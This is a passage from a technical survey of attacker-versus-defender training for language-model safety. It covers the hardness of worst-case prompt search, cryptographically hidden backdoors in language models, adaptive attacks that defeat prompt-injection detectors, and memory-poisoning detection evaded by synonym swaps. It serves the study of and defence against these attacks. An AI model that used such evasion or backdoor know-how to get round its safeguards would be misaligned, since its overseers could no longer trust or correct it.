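The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms. For any such list, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied at once. One can think of the prompt as giving the variables' values and the network as checking the clauses.

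An exact attack oracle would have to solve this problem. If the judge counts only the chosen answer as harmful, the loss *u*(*a*, θ) is the probability of that answer, so the worst prompt is the one that makes it most likely.

Approximating the worst prompt is also hard. Yu and colleagues prove that the search is still NP-complete when the model always picks the most likely token. The model then either gives the chosen answer or doesn't, so the loss is 0 or 1. If some prompt has a loss of 1, an oracle with a guaranteed error below 1 must return such a prompt. So unless P = NP, no efficient search can guarantee any ε_A below 1 for every transformer.

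The phrase "for every transformer" includes networks built to encode logic problems, which are the hard cases in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the search is hard for a model trained on ordinary text, and the success of existing attacks shows that harmful prompts are often easy to find. Even when the worst prompt is hard to find, the model isn't protected from attackers, who need only one prompt that is harmful enough.

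A developer has the harder task of ruling out every harmful prompt, which takes an argument that covers all of *A*. Most complexity theorists believe that for problems like this one, some true statements that "no harmful prompt exists" have no short proof.

### Failures that no efficient search can find

Someone can also build a model so that its failures are hard to find. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) defines a backdoored language model as one that behaves almost exactly like a normal model unless a message hidden in the prompt meets a condition. That condition can be a cryptographic check. If it requires a valid digital signature, for example, finding a prompt that passes is as hard as forging the signature.

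There can be many harmful prompts even when a random search is very unlikely to find one. Suppose a random prompt passes the check with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Then about 3 × 10⁵⁵ of the 20-token prompts trigger the harmful behaviour, but a random search that tried a trillion prompts per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to find one. The measured worst case would be close to 0, even though the true worst case could be 1.

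Ordinary safety training is unlikely to create such a check by accident. But the construction means that no general-purpose search has a small error on every model that people can build. To bound ε_A, a developer has to use facts about the particular model, such as who trained it and how.

### Attacking a mixture of models

The attacker's oracle in the double oracle loop must find the best prompt against a mixture of models, which is harder than attacking one model. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) studies this problem for image classifiers. The attacker adds a limited amount of noise to an image, and the defender draws a classifier at random from a fixed list.

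Together, *n* classifiers with *k* possible labels can give at most *k*ⁿ combinations of answers. The noise patterns that produce a given combination form a region, and the attacker's expected success is constant within it. An exact attacker can therefore look for one allowed pattern in each region and keep the best. For linear classifiers the regions are convex, so a standard solver can search each one.

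With two labels, 5 classifiers can create up to 32 regions, and 30 can create more than a billion. A single linear classifier is easy to attack, because the attacker can push the image straight across the boundary between the labels. But Perdomo and Singer prove that the problem is NP-complete when the number of classifiers can grow, even if every classifier is linear and has only two labels.

The hard part is choosing which models to fool. Suppose the defender uses three models with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. One prompt always breaks the most likely model but neither of the others, so it causes a loss of 0.4. A second prompt breaks only the other two and causes a loss of 0.6. A search that begins by attacking the most likely model may never find the second prompt.

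Finding the best attack is much easier when a single noise pattern fools every classifier on the list. Perdomo and Singer show that for linear classifiers, a gradient method then gets close to the best response in polynomial time, and such patterns often existed in their experiments. But a good defensive mixture combines models with different weaknesses, so fewer prompts break all of them. The attack search may therefore get worse as the defence gets better, and both changes would lower the measured worst case.

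The search also takes more queries. If a mixture contains 30 models and the attacker tests every prompt on all of them, GCG's budget of 256,000 queries becomes about 7.7 million.

### Testing searches where the answer is known

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured how much a search misses, using games large enough to need a learned attacker but simple enough that researchers know the exact best response. They trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and tree search against a fixed opponent. In two small games, Leduc poker and liar's dice, their neural network attackers found between 86% and 97% of the gains available from exploiting the opponent.

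They then tested their attacker on a version of Texas hold 'em with about 4 × 10¹³ information states, against opponents simple enough to analyse by hand. They compared it with an older search that relies on a poker rule of thumb. The numbers are gains in big blinds per game, a standard unit of betting.

| Opponent | Exact best response | Learned search | Poker rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
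| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned search missed almost a third of the available gain against an opponent that always calls. The older search did well against this opponent because its rule of thumb assumes that behaviour, but it missed over a third of the gain against the random player. Running both searches and keeping the better result would have come within about 1% of the exact value each time. This is also a safe way to combine attacks on a language model, because every loss found is a valid lower bound on the worst case.

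Timbers and colleagues report that the older search sometimes did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also raise, even though it could still fold or call in the second case. A red team that gives its attacker more tools may similarly find fewer failures.

Without an exact answer, a falling attack score is hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against Solly, an AI player for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, at different stages of Solly's training. The attackers won about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but some of the drop could have come from the attackers failing to find weaknesses that were still there. The paper therefore treats its scores as lower bounds on how exploitable Solly is.

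### How much attacks on language models miss

For language models, the best available check is to compare a weak search with a stronger one. Nasr and colleagues made this comparison for 12 defences. One of them, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to ignore prompt injections. A benchmark's fixed list of attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and a search adapted to the defence succeeded 96%. As an attack oracle, the fixed list therefore had an average error of at least 0.94.

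Against MELON, which runs the model a second time to detect injections, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% with full information. PIGuard, a filter that classifies inputs as safe or unsafe, was more resistant than the study's three other filters, but the attack still succeeded 71% of the time.

The most relevant case for a double oracle loop is Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a minimax objective. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some adaptive ones and GCG. Nasr and colleagues then trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and got past the detector in every case. Minimax training can only prepare a defence for the attacks found by the search inside the training loop, and that search was evidently too weak.

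Even the stronger automated searches missed some failures. On a selected subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human red-teaming competition together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, because more than 500 people took part and one success was enough. But their successes show that a working attack existed in the nearly a third of cases where the automated search failed.

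Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence robust, even when no attack breaks it. They do support one part of the double oracle approach, searching for new attacks during training. In earlier work on image classifiers, training gave meaningful robustness only when developers did this, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for.

### Attackers that narrow as they learn

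A learned attacker can also search less widely as training goes on. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a language model to write attacks, 16 per iteration for each of 96 harmful requests. The attacker's only reward was an automated judge's mark of success or failure for each attack. In one run, the defender stayed frozen. In two others, it trained on successful attacks after every second iteration, and one of these runs halved the attacker's learning rate.

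Tava measured diversity by the average distance between numerical representations of attacks on the same request. Diversity retention is this distance divided by its value for the untrained attacker.

| | Frozen defender | Co-trained defender | Co-trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention, iteration 12 | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention, iteration 24 | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |
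| Success rate, iteration 12 | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.163 |
| Success rate, iteration 24 | 0.673 | 0.837 | 0.534 |

All the success rates are against the untrained defender. At iteration 12, co-training seems to preserve most of the attacker's diversity, but by iteration 24 the advantage has almost disappeared. Updating the defender apparently delays the loss of diversity but doesn't prevent it.

The difference at iteration 12 may be partly chance, because there was only one run of each kind. The frozen and co-trained runs had the same settings until the first defender update, yet their diversity retention already differed by then (1.074 for the frozen run and 0.915 for the co-trained run). Attacks also became longer during training, and adjusting for length raises the final values somewhat, to 0.57 for the frozen defender and 0.68 for the co-trained one.

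The likely cause is the reward. Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest. Rewarding an attacker only for success therefore favors repeating what has worked, whether or not the defender changes.

Some narrowing is harmless in a double oracle loop, because a best response to a fixed mixture can be a single prompt and the list of earlier prompts supplies the variety. But the attacker may settle on a good attack before finding a better one. Late in the frozen and co-trained runs, at least 80% of the training attacks began with the same four words, although attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time. If the defender learned to refuse everything with that opening and the next search started from the same attacker, that search could find few successful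 attacks even though many others still worked. Starting each search from an untrained attacker would reduce this risk but take more computation.

### Where an exact attack oracle exists

An exact oracle is possible when the attack set is small enough to check completely. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* stores the estimated payoff of every attack policy in its library against every defence found so far. To find the attacker's best response to a mixture of defences, the program averages each policy's payoffs over that mixture and picks the policy with the highest average.

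A red team could do the same with a library of 10,000 known jailbreaks. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,600 sampled answers per prompt are enough to put all 10,000 estimated losses within 0.05 of their true values with 95% probability. That is 26 million answers per round, which takes a lot of compute but is possible for a small model. The resulting bound applies only to prompts in the library.

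A developer can also make *A* smaller. If a system accepts only a form with three fields and 20 options in each, there are 8,000 possible inputs, and the developer can test them all. This works for some narrow applications, but not for a chatbot that has to read free text.

Other attack sets are too large to list but have a structure that an exact search can use. In the security games that Jain and colleagues solved for Mumbai's roads, the exact oracles are integer programs, which are optimization problems with whole-number variables. For example, a variable can be 1 if the attacker's route uses a street and 0 if it doesn't. The solver divides the routes into groups and discards any group that it can prove contains no route better than the best found so far. As it runs, it also keeps a proven limit on how good any other route can be. The difference between that limit and the value of the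 best route found is a valid ε_A, so the solver can stop early and still provide a guarantee. Because the problem is NP-hard, the search can take too long on some maps, but others can still be solved exactly.

*Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures* (Wang, Rezaei and Ziebart, 2017) gives an example where exact best responses are also fast to compute. A program learns to match the words of a sentence with those of its translation. It plays against an adversary that chooses the "correct" labels to minimize the program's score while staying close to patterns in the training data. A 5-word sentence with an 8-word translation has 40 word pairs. The adversary gives each pair one of three labels and the program gives it one of two, so the full game has 6⁴⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³¹, entries.

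The adversary alone has 3⁴⁰ choices, or about 10¹⁹, but doesn't have to check them all. One of its labels marks a match as certain. Once the number of certain matches is fixed, each word pair contributes separately to the expected score. The adversary can then sort the pairs by how much it would lose by labeling each one "certain", and give that label to the pairs where it would lose least. It does this short calculation 41 times, once for each number of certain matches from 0 to 40, and keeps the best result.

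This shortcut works because the labels interact only through their total count. But changing one word in a prompt can alter the effect of all the others, and nobody has found a similar way to break up a language model's loss.

### Bounding the error with a certificate

A developer can also bound ε_A without finding the worst prompt by using a certificate, which is a proof that no input in a given set causes a loss above some number *C*. The worst case then lies between the highest loss found and *C*, so ε_A is at most the difference between them. If the attack search finds a loss of 0.12 and the certificate gives 0.30, ε_A is at most 0.18, and the worst case is at most 0.30 however poor the search was.

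One way to get a certificate is to bound the loss over a continuous region that contains the discrete prompts. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, or a point in space, and the loss can sometimes be bounded over a region of such points. The bound holds for every prompt in the region, but it can be much too high because the region also contains points that don't correspond to any text.

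Certificates of this kind are most useful for small changes to a known input, and rewording a prompt may not be a small change. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) illustrates this with a detector for memory poisoning, an attack that plants harmful entries in an AI agent's stored memory. The agent retrieves the entries most similar to a user's query, so a planted entry has to resemble a query to be retrieved. The detector therefore rejects entries that are unusually similar to recent queries.

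Gowda proves that, for a simple version of the detector, any small continuous change that makes an entry less suspicious also makes the agent less likely to retrieve it. The paper also guarantees detection when an entry is sufficiently more similar to the targeted query than harmless entries are, provided the query is typical of recent ones. In the experiments, combinations of defences caught every attack in the main comparison without false alarms. But replacing words with synonyms evaded detection, and the agent still retrieved the entry almost as often. The proof about continuous changes doesn't cover these replacements, because they are discrete.

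Yu and colleagues derive a bound that covers all prompts of a given length from the fact that there are fewer short prompts than long answers. For a fixed model and query, a prompt can make at most one answer more likely than not. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many 21-token answers as 20-token prompts, so at most one in 50,000 of those answers has a 20-token prompt that makes it more likely than not. But the argument doesn't identify which answers these are, and they could include all the harmful ones.

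Certificates for single models can also give a loose bound for a mixture. Their weighted average is a valid upper bound on the mixture's worst-case loss, but it is too high when no single prompt is the worst for every model. In the original two-prompt example, θ = 0 and θ = 1 each have a worst case of 1, so the average is 1, while the mixture's true worst case is 0.5. To prove the lower number, a developer would have to bound each prompt's weighted average loss across all the models. Perdomo and Singer showed that this joint problem can be NP-hard even when every model is linear.

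## What an equilibrium guarantees for a deployed model

Suppose the attack search and the training were exact, and the loop stopped at an equilibrium with a mixture *p* of prompts and a mixture *q* of models. The developer releases *q*, and users send it prompts that may be very different from those in *p*.

### Prompts the attacker never sends

No prompt in *A* can cause an expected loss above the game value *V* against *q*, even if *p* never uses that prompt. If some prompt did, the attacker could gain by sending only that prompt, so *p* and *q* would not be an equilibrium. An equilibrium in which the attacker mixes 15 prompts therefore bounds the expected loss from each of the 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. The bound also holds for attackers who are careless or have unusual goals, because it depends only on the defence.

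Every prompt that *p* uses causes a loss of exactly *V*, because the weighted average of their losses is *V* and none exceeds it. An unused prompt can cause any loss from 0 to *V*. At an ε-equilibrium, no prompt causes a loss above *V* + 2ε, because the expected loss may be up to ε above *V* and the attacker may add up to another ε by switching prompts.

The argument depends on the game being zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is something other than the defender's loss, the attacker might leave a very harmful prompt unused at equilibrium because a different prompt gives a higher reward.

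### The Self-RedTeam theorem

A bound of *V* is reassuring only if *V* is low. Liu and colleagues, whose Self-RedTeam method trains one language model as both attacker and defender, make the stronger claim that at equilibrium the defender's answer to every prompt is safe.

In their game, a reward model scores each exchange from −1 to 1, and the defender wants a high score. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. A plain refusal scores exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. The proof is by contradiction:

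1. Suppose the defender's equilibrium answer to some prompt scores −1.
2. An attacker who always sends that prompt pushes the expected reward down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium reward is −1.
3. A defender who refuses everything would earn 0 against the same attacker. The defender can therefore gain by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

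On a loss scale from 0 to 1, a reward of 1 is a loss of 0, and a refusal is a loss of 0.5. The theorem then becomes *V* ≤ 0.5, just as the refusal cost *c* capped the value of the two-by-two game.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. The theorem also applies only to the safety reward, while the actual training adds rewards for formatting answers correctly and for keeping the original intent of a rewritten prompt. Because those extra rewards would break the zero-sum structure, Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on which policies each player may choose, and conclude that the theorem applies unchanged.

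That conclusion also requires that some permitted defender answers every harmless request and is still safe on every harmful one. Step 3 of the proof has the defender refuse everything, which breaks the limit against refusing harmless requests. A defender that meets both requirements may not exist. For example, if the model is too small to tell one particular harmful request from a harmless one, every permitted defender answers both. The attacker then sends the harmful one, and the game has an equilibrium with a reward of −1.

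### Safe on average

The proof assumes that the defender gives a single answer, with a single score, to each prompt. If the model samples its answers, as language models usually do, the same argument shows only that the *expected* reward is at least 0 for every prompt.

Suppose safe answers to a prompt score *r*, unsafe ones score −1, and the model gives an unsafe answer with probability *x*. The expected reward is (1 − *x*)*r* − *x*, which is at least 0 whenever

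*x* ≤ *r*/(1 + *r*).

If *r* is 0.1, the model may give an unsafe answer about 9% of the time, and if *r* is 1, half the time. The model may therefore give unsafe answers more often when the reward for helpful answers is higher.

An exact equilibrium can reach this limit. Suppose the attacker has two prompts. One asks for something harmful, and the best possible reply is a refusal, which scores 0. The other is an ordinary request, for which a good answer scores 1 and an unsafe answer scores −1. The attacker always sends the harmful request, and the defender always refuses it. If sent the ordinary request, the defender would give the good answer half the time and the unsafe one otherwise, for an average of 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to the ordinary request, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answer to a request the attacker never sends. But a real user who sends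 the ordinary request gets an unsafe answer half the time.

The limit is looser still at an ε-equilibrium, because the expected reward on a prompt can be as low as −2ε. With *r* = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the highest possible rate of unsafe answers doubles to about 18%.

### Requiring the best answer to every prompt

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness and uses a stricter equilibrium to remove it. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender's reply must be optimal for every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. In the example above, the defender would have to give the good answer to the ordinary request every time.

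Their theorem assumes that every prompt has some reply, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0. It concludes that every reply the defender gives with positive probability has a reward of at least 0. To prove this, let *M* be the highest reward available for a given prompt. The defender can earn *M* by always giving the best reply, so an optimal defender must average *M*. No reply scores above *M*, so sometimes giving a reply that scores less would pull the average below *M*. Every reply the defender gives therefore scores *M*, which is at least 0.

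The attacker plays no part in this proof. The theorem amounts to saying that a model which always gives the highest-scoring reply never gives an unsafe one, provided that a safe reply exists and scores higher. This holds only if the rewards are set carefully. In training, Wen and colleagues give 1 point for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one, then add 0.5 if the model refuses or answers appropriately and subtract 0.5 if it doesn't. An unsafe answer to a harmless request therefore totals −0.5. If the second reward were worth more than 1 point, that total would be positive and the answer would count as safe under the theorem.

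The assumption of optimal replies is very strong. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every string some probability, including unsafe ones, so it cannot meet this assumption exactly unless all replies to a prompt score the same. A model that always chose the most likely token could meet it, but its loss would then jump as its parameters change. The model also uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can't optimize each reply separately.

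An approximate version of the theorem is more useful. If the expected reward for a given prompt is within ε of the best possible, and unsafe answers score −1, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most ε/(1 + *M*), which is no more than ε. But a developer would have to show that the expected reward is this close to the best possible for every prompt in *A*.

The double oracle loop doesn't do that, because the defender's oracle only has to do well on the prompts in *p*. In principle, a developer could make the attacker send every prompt with some small probability, so that an exact best response would have to be optimal on every prompt. But if the attacker spread 1% of its probability evenly over 10⁹⁴ prompts, each would have a probability of 10⁻⁹⁶, and an oracle with any realistic error could still do badly on any one of them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding an exact solution is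 generally infeasible for language models, and train the two players in turns instead.

### What the attacker knows and how often they can try

An equilibrium defence may also be a mixture of models, and its guarantee then depends on how the developer deploys it. In the earlier example with losses 1 − (1 − θ)² and 1 − θ², the equal mixture of θ = 0 and θ = 1 has a worst-case loss of 0.5, while the best single model, θ = 0.5, has 0.75. The mixture's advantage depends on the attacker choosing a prompt without knowing which model will answer and getting only one attempt. If the loss is the probability of a harmful answer, the attacker's chance of success changes as follows.

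| Defence | What the attacker can do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | Try once | 0.75 |
| Equal mixture | Try once without knowing the draw | 0.5 |
| Equal mixture | Try once knowing the draw | 1 |
| Equal mixture | Try five times, with a new draw each time | 0.97 |
| Equal mixture | Try twice against the same draw | 1 |
| θ = 0.5 | Try five times | 0.999 |

Knowing the probabilities in *q* doesn't help the attacker, but an attacker who also knows which model was drawn can use the worst prompt for that model. The expected loss is then the weighted average of the models' separate worst-case losses. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so the mixture is no better than the single model with the lowest worst-case loss, and here it is worse.

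If the system keeps one model for a whole conversation, an attacker could start with a harmless question and try to identify the model from the style of its answer. In this example, an attacker who identifies the model with probability *s* succeeds with probability *s*. The mixture is better than θ = 0.5 only if *s* is below 0.75.

Drawing a new model for each message prevents this, but it helps an attacker who retries. All five of an attacker's attempts fail with probability 0.5⁵, so at least one succeeds with probability 31/32, or about 0.97. Keeping the same draw is no better, since the attacker can try one prompt and then the other. In the last row, the single model θ = 0.5 does even worse over five attempts. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 5% over five attempts with new draws, the loss per attempt must be below about 0.01. For 100 attempts, it must be below about 0.0005.

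*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. Suppose a randomized image classifier labels each of many attacked images correctly 90% of the time. The chance that it labels a given image correctly 20 times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the developer fixes the random numbers in advance, the classifier labels about 90% of the images correctly, and resubmitting an image always gives the same label.

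Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed-noise version, even with 100 noisy copies per vote.

They also made three random defences deterministic and attacked both versions. Two were about as robust as before, though one of them, the voting defence, needed at least five noisy copies. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Fixing its noise lowered its accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, but alternating between only three noise patterns brought it back to 88%. Some variation therefore made DiffPure harder to attack, although Lucas and colleagues advise developers to avoid randomness when possible.

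Fixed random numbers would probably help a chatbot less. They stop an attacker from getting a different answer by resending the same prompt, but the attacker can still get one by changing a word.

### Do random defences help image classifiers?

Most research on random defences concerns image classifiers, with an attacker who can change each input slightly. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues argued in *Randomization matters* (2020) that a random classifier can outperform any deterministic one. On CIFAR-10, their method kept 55% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

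Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both attacker and defender randomize. They prove that an attacker who commits to a random attack before seeing the defence can then do as much harm as one who responds to the defence. If the defender must use a single classifier, the attacker may gain by moving second.

Their example has data points on a line. Half of the points are at 0 and are labeled negative. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these are labeled positive. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier labels everything below −½ positive, and the other labels everything above ½ positive. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every point. If the defender picks between them by tossing a coin, the attacker can still make both wrong on the positive points by moving them to 0. But the attacker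 has to move each negative point either left or right, and only one classifier misclassifies it. The coin toss therefore lowers the error rate under attack from 1 to 3/4.

However, a classifier that labels everything negative has an error rate of 1/2 whatever the attacker does, because it is wrong only on the positive half. Mixing the two original classifiers therefore does better than using either one alone, but worse than using this trivial classifier, which was not on the list.

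Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of up to four neural networks on CIFAR-10. The mixtures were more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network, but only by a little over 1 percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues say the experiments required too much computation for them to draw precise conclusions.

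Later attacks cast doubt on the larger gains. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) argues that standard attacks work poorly against mixtures, so the reported robustness gives "a false sense of security", and proposes an attack better suited to them. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then examined when such mixtures are useful at all.

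Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact condition, for an attacker who knows the classifiers but not the draw. For each input, take the share of the mixture that the attacker can fool one classifier at a time, and subtract the largest share that a single change fools at once. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a coin game that neither player can win by being predictable. They prove that

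error of the mixture = average error of its classifiers − average matching penny gap.

The mixture therefore beats the best single classifier exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the classifiers' average error and the best classifier's error. In the two-prompt example, the attacker needs different prompts to break θ = 0 and θ = 1, so any one prompt breaks only half of the mixture and the gap is 0.5. The two models' average worst case is 1, which is 0.25 above that of θ = 0.5. The gap is larger than this, so the mixture does better. If the same prompt broke both models, the gap would be 0 and mixing would not help.

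Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that with only two labels, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a given randomized one. The developer can find it by applying a cutoff to the randomized classifier's probability of outputting "positive". The randomized classifier's error is at least the average error over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, so some cutoff does at least as well. In Meunier and colleagues' example, every cutoff below 1/2 gives an error of 1, and every cutoff of 1/2 or more labels everything negative, for an error of 1/2. The average is 3/4, the same as the coin toss's error.

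With more than two labels, randomness can help even when the developer can use any classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, arrange five inputs with different labels in a ring, so that the attacker can make each input look the same as either of its neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect at most one of any two neighbours, and so at most two of the five inputs, which makes its error at least 3/5. A random classifier that splits its answers equally wherever two inputs overlap has an error of 1/2. In other examples, the advantage of randomness approaches 1/2.

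All these results assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution and that the attacker can only distort them. In red-teaming, the attacker also chooses which request to make, so randomness can help even a filter with two outputs. Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one can both be worded as the same text. A deterministic filter gets one of them wrong, and the attacker will pick that one, for a loss of 1. A filter that tosses a coin has an expected loss of 0.5 on each. If both requests were equally common and the attacker could not choose between them, the deterministic filter would also have an expected loss of 0.5.

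If a random filter is right more than half the time on every prompt, the developer can remove the randomness by voting. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a method that draws several sets of random numbers in advance, fixes them, and takes the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Suppose a mixture of deterministic filters is wrong with probability at most 0.2 on every prompt. By Hoeffding's inequality, a vote among *t* filters drawn from this mixture is wrong on a given prompt with probability at most e^(−0.18*t*). For *t* = 1,300, these bounds add up to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ over all 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, so the majority vote is almost certainly right on every prompt. Retrying a prompt or knowing which filters were drawn would then not help the attacker. But each request would need 1,300 filter runs, and the developer would first have to know that no prompt has an error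 rate above 0.2.

### Putting a mixture into one model

A language model that samples is already random, so a single model can sometimes do the work of a mixture. It has to give each answer *y* to each prompt *a* with the same probability as the mixture does:

π(*y* | *a*) = Σ *q*(θ) π_θ(*y* | *a*),

where π_θ(*y* | *a*) is the probability that model θ gives answer *y*. The loss is an average over answers, so the single model then has the same loss as the mixture on every prompt. If every such average corresponds to some model the defender can choose, the set of policies is closed under mixing, and the defender never needs more than one model.

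The set in the two-prompt example isn't closed, because no θ from 0 to 1 matches the mixture's loss on both prompts. The model's single parameter can't represent behaving like θ = 0 half the time and like θ = 1 the other half.

Averaging the models' token probabilities with fixed weights doesn't reproduce the mixture either. Suppose one model always writes "Yes, certainly" and another always writes "No, sorry". An equal average at each step would produce "Yes, sorry" a quarter of the time. To imitate the mixture, the single model has to finish whichever reply its first word began. If the mixture keeps one model for a whole conversation, the single model also has to stay consistent with its earlier replies, and those can reveal which model it is imitating, just as the mixture's replies can reveal which model was drawn.

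*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) examines how large a network has to be to replace a mixture. A single network generally can't reproduce a mixture of networks its own size, but one about *K* times as large can reproduce the average output of *K* smaller ones. Gidel and colleagues prove a similar result, with a small error, for mixtures of networks that each turn one random number into a choice. Their proofs cover simple networks rather than language models, but they give a rough idea of the size needed. Two models with 7 billion parameters would need about 14 billion in one network. The 10,800 models that Lipton and Young's formula allows for ε = 0.1 would need about 76 trillion, although far fewer models may be enough.

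The equilibrium that Gidel and colleagues obtain for a single pair of networks is also weaker than an ordinary one. It guarantees that neither network loses by more than about ε to an opponent up to a certain size, but larger opponents may still win by more. That size limit grows only with the square root of the network's own size. In an experiment on Colonel Blotto with three battlefields, a single pair of small networks became harder to exploit during training, so one network can learn useful random play in a small game.

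A developer could also train one model to imitate the mixture's answers. If, on every prompt, the new model's probability of giving an answer from any given set is within δ of the mixture's, the worst-case loss rises by at most δ. But imitation training compares the new model with the mixture only on the training prompts, so the developer would have to search all of *A* again for the new model's worst prompt. Even a perfect copy of a mixture with a loss of 0.5 would fail at least once in five attempts 97% of the time.

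## Attacker and defender training systems for language models

Several research groups have trained attacking and defending language models against each other. Of the six systems below, only the Gamified Red Teaming Solver stores both sides' earlier models and solves a restricted game in every round. The other five skip the restricted game, which makes them simpler to run but leaves the developer without the two bounds that determine when the double oracle algorithm stops.

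### The Gamified Red Teaming Solver

The Gamified Red Teaming Solver (GRTS), which Ma and colleagues first described in 2023, is a version of policy-space response oracles. Each choice in its game is a whole language model, so the attacker picks a model rather than a prompt. The attacking and defending models hold a three-round conversation. The first message comes from a dataset of human-written prompts, and the attacking model writes the other two. A toxicity model gives harmful replies positive scores and safe replies negative ones. All the models have 3 billion parameters.

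The attacker population starts with one model fine-tuned on hostile conversations, and the defender population starts with one ordinary chat model. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn from the current defender mixture.
2. Train a new defender against attackers drawn from the current attacker mixture.
3. Let the new models talk to every stored opponent, and enter the average scores in a payoff table.
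4. Solve the table as a small zero-sum game, which gives the mixtures for the next iteration.

The oracle in the first two steps is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model in small increments to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Each best response takes about 20,000 conversations, so 15 iterations with two best responses each take about 600,000. Each new attacker starts from the original fine-tuned model, not from the latest attacker. This should limit the narrowing that Tava observed in an attacker that kept training.

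Ma and colleagues also add a diversity bonus, so the new attacker maximizes its score plus τ times a measure of how much the stored attackers' outputs differ from each other and from its own. The bonus helps the search spread out, but the oracle no longer looks only for the most harmful attacker. Because the chosen attacker has the highest total, it can be less harmful than the most harmful attacker only by as much as its bonus is larger. If the bonus varies by at most *B* between attackers, it adds at most *B* to the attacker's oracle error.

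### What GRTS achieved

Over 15 iterations, measured exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 in units of toxicity score. Average scores in the paper's experiments run from about −15 to +10, so 0.8 is about 3% of that range.

This is a large drop, but 0.8 is only a lower bound on the true gap because the oracles are approximate. The paper's pseudocode for exploitability also takes only the stored models and a uniform mixture over them as inputs. If the program trains no new models for this calculation, the result measures how much a player could gain by switching to a stored model and doesn't cover attackers outside that set.

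The success rate of the dataset's opening prompts fell from 52% to 1%. The success rate in the later rounds, where the trained attacker writes the messages, ended at about 10%. The final attacker succeeded 70% of the time against the original defender, compared with 40% for the original attacker.

The best evidence for keeping populations comes from a comparison with models that trained against one fixed opponent.

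| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | Trained against that attacker | −9.65 |
| GRTS | Trained against a fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | Fixed opponent | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | GRTS | −6.90 |

The defender in the first two rows looks very safe against the attacker it trained on but fails badly against another one, so a developer who ran only the first test would have released it.

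Ma and colleagues also tested individual attackers from the population on larger open models. On the third message, the attacker from iteration 12 succeeded 56% of the time against OpenChat 3.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 28% for the original attacker and 19% for one trained against a fixed defender. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the three rates were 13%, 0% and 3%. The attacker from iteration 5 was often no better than the original, so the early iterations did not reliably produce attacks that worked on other models.

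Ma and colleagues also report that the spread of payoffs grew and then shrank during training. They take this as a sign of cycles, in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. But payoffs can spread out just as much when each new model beats all the earlier ones.

### Does the convergence proposition apply?

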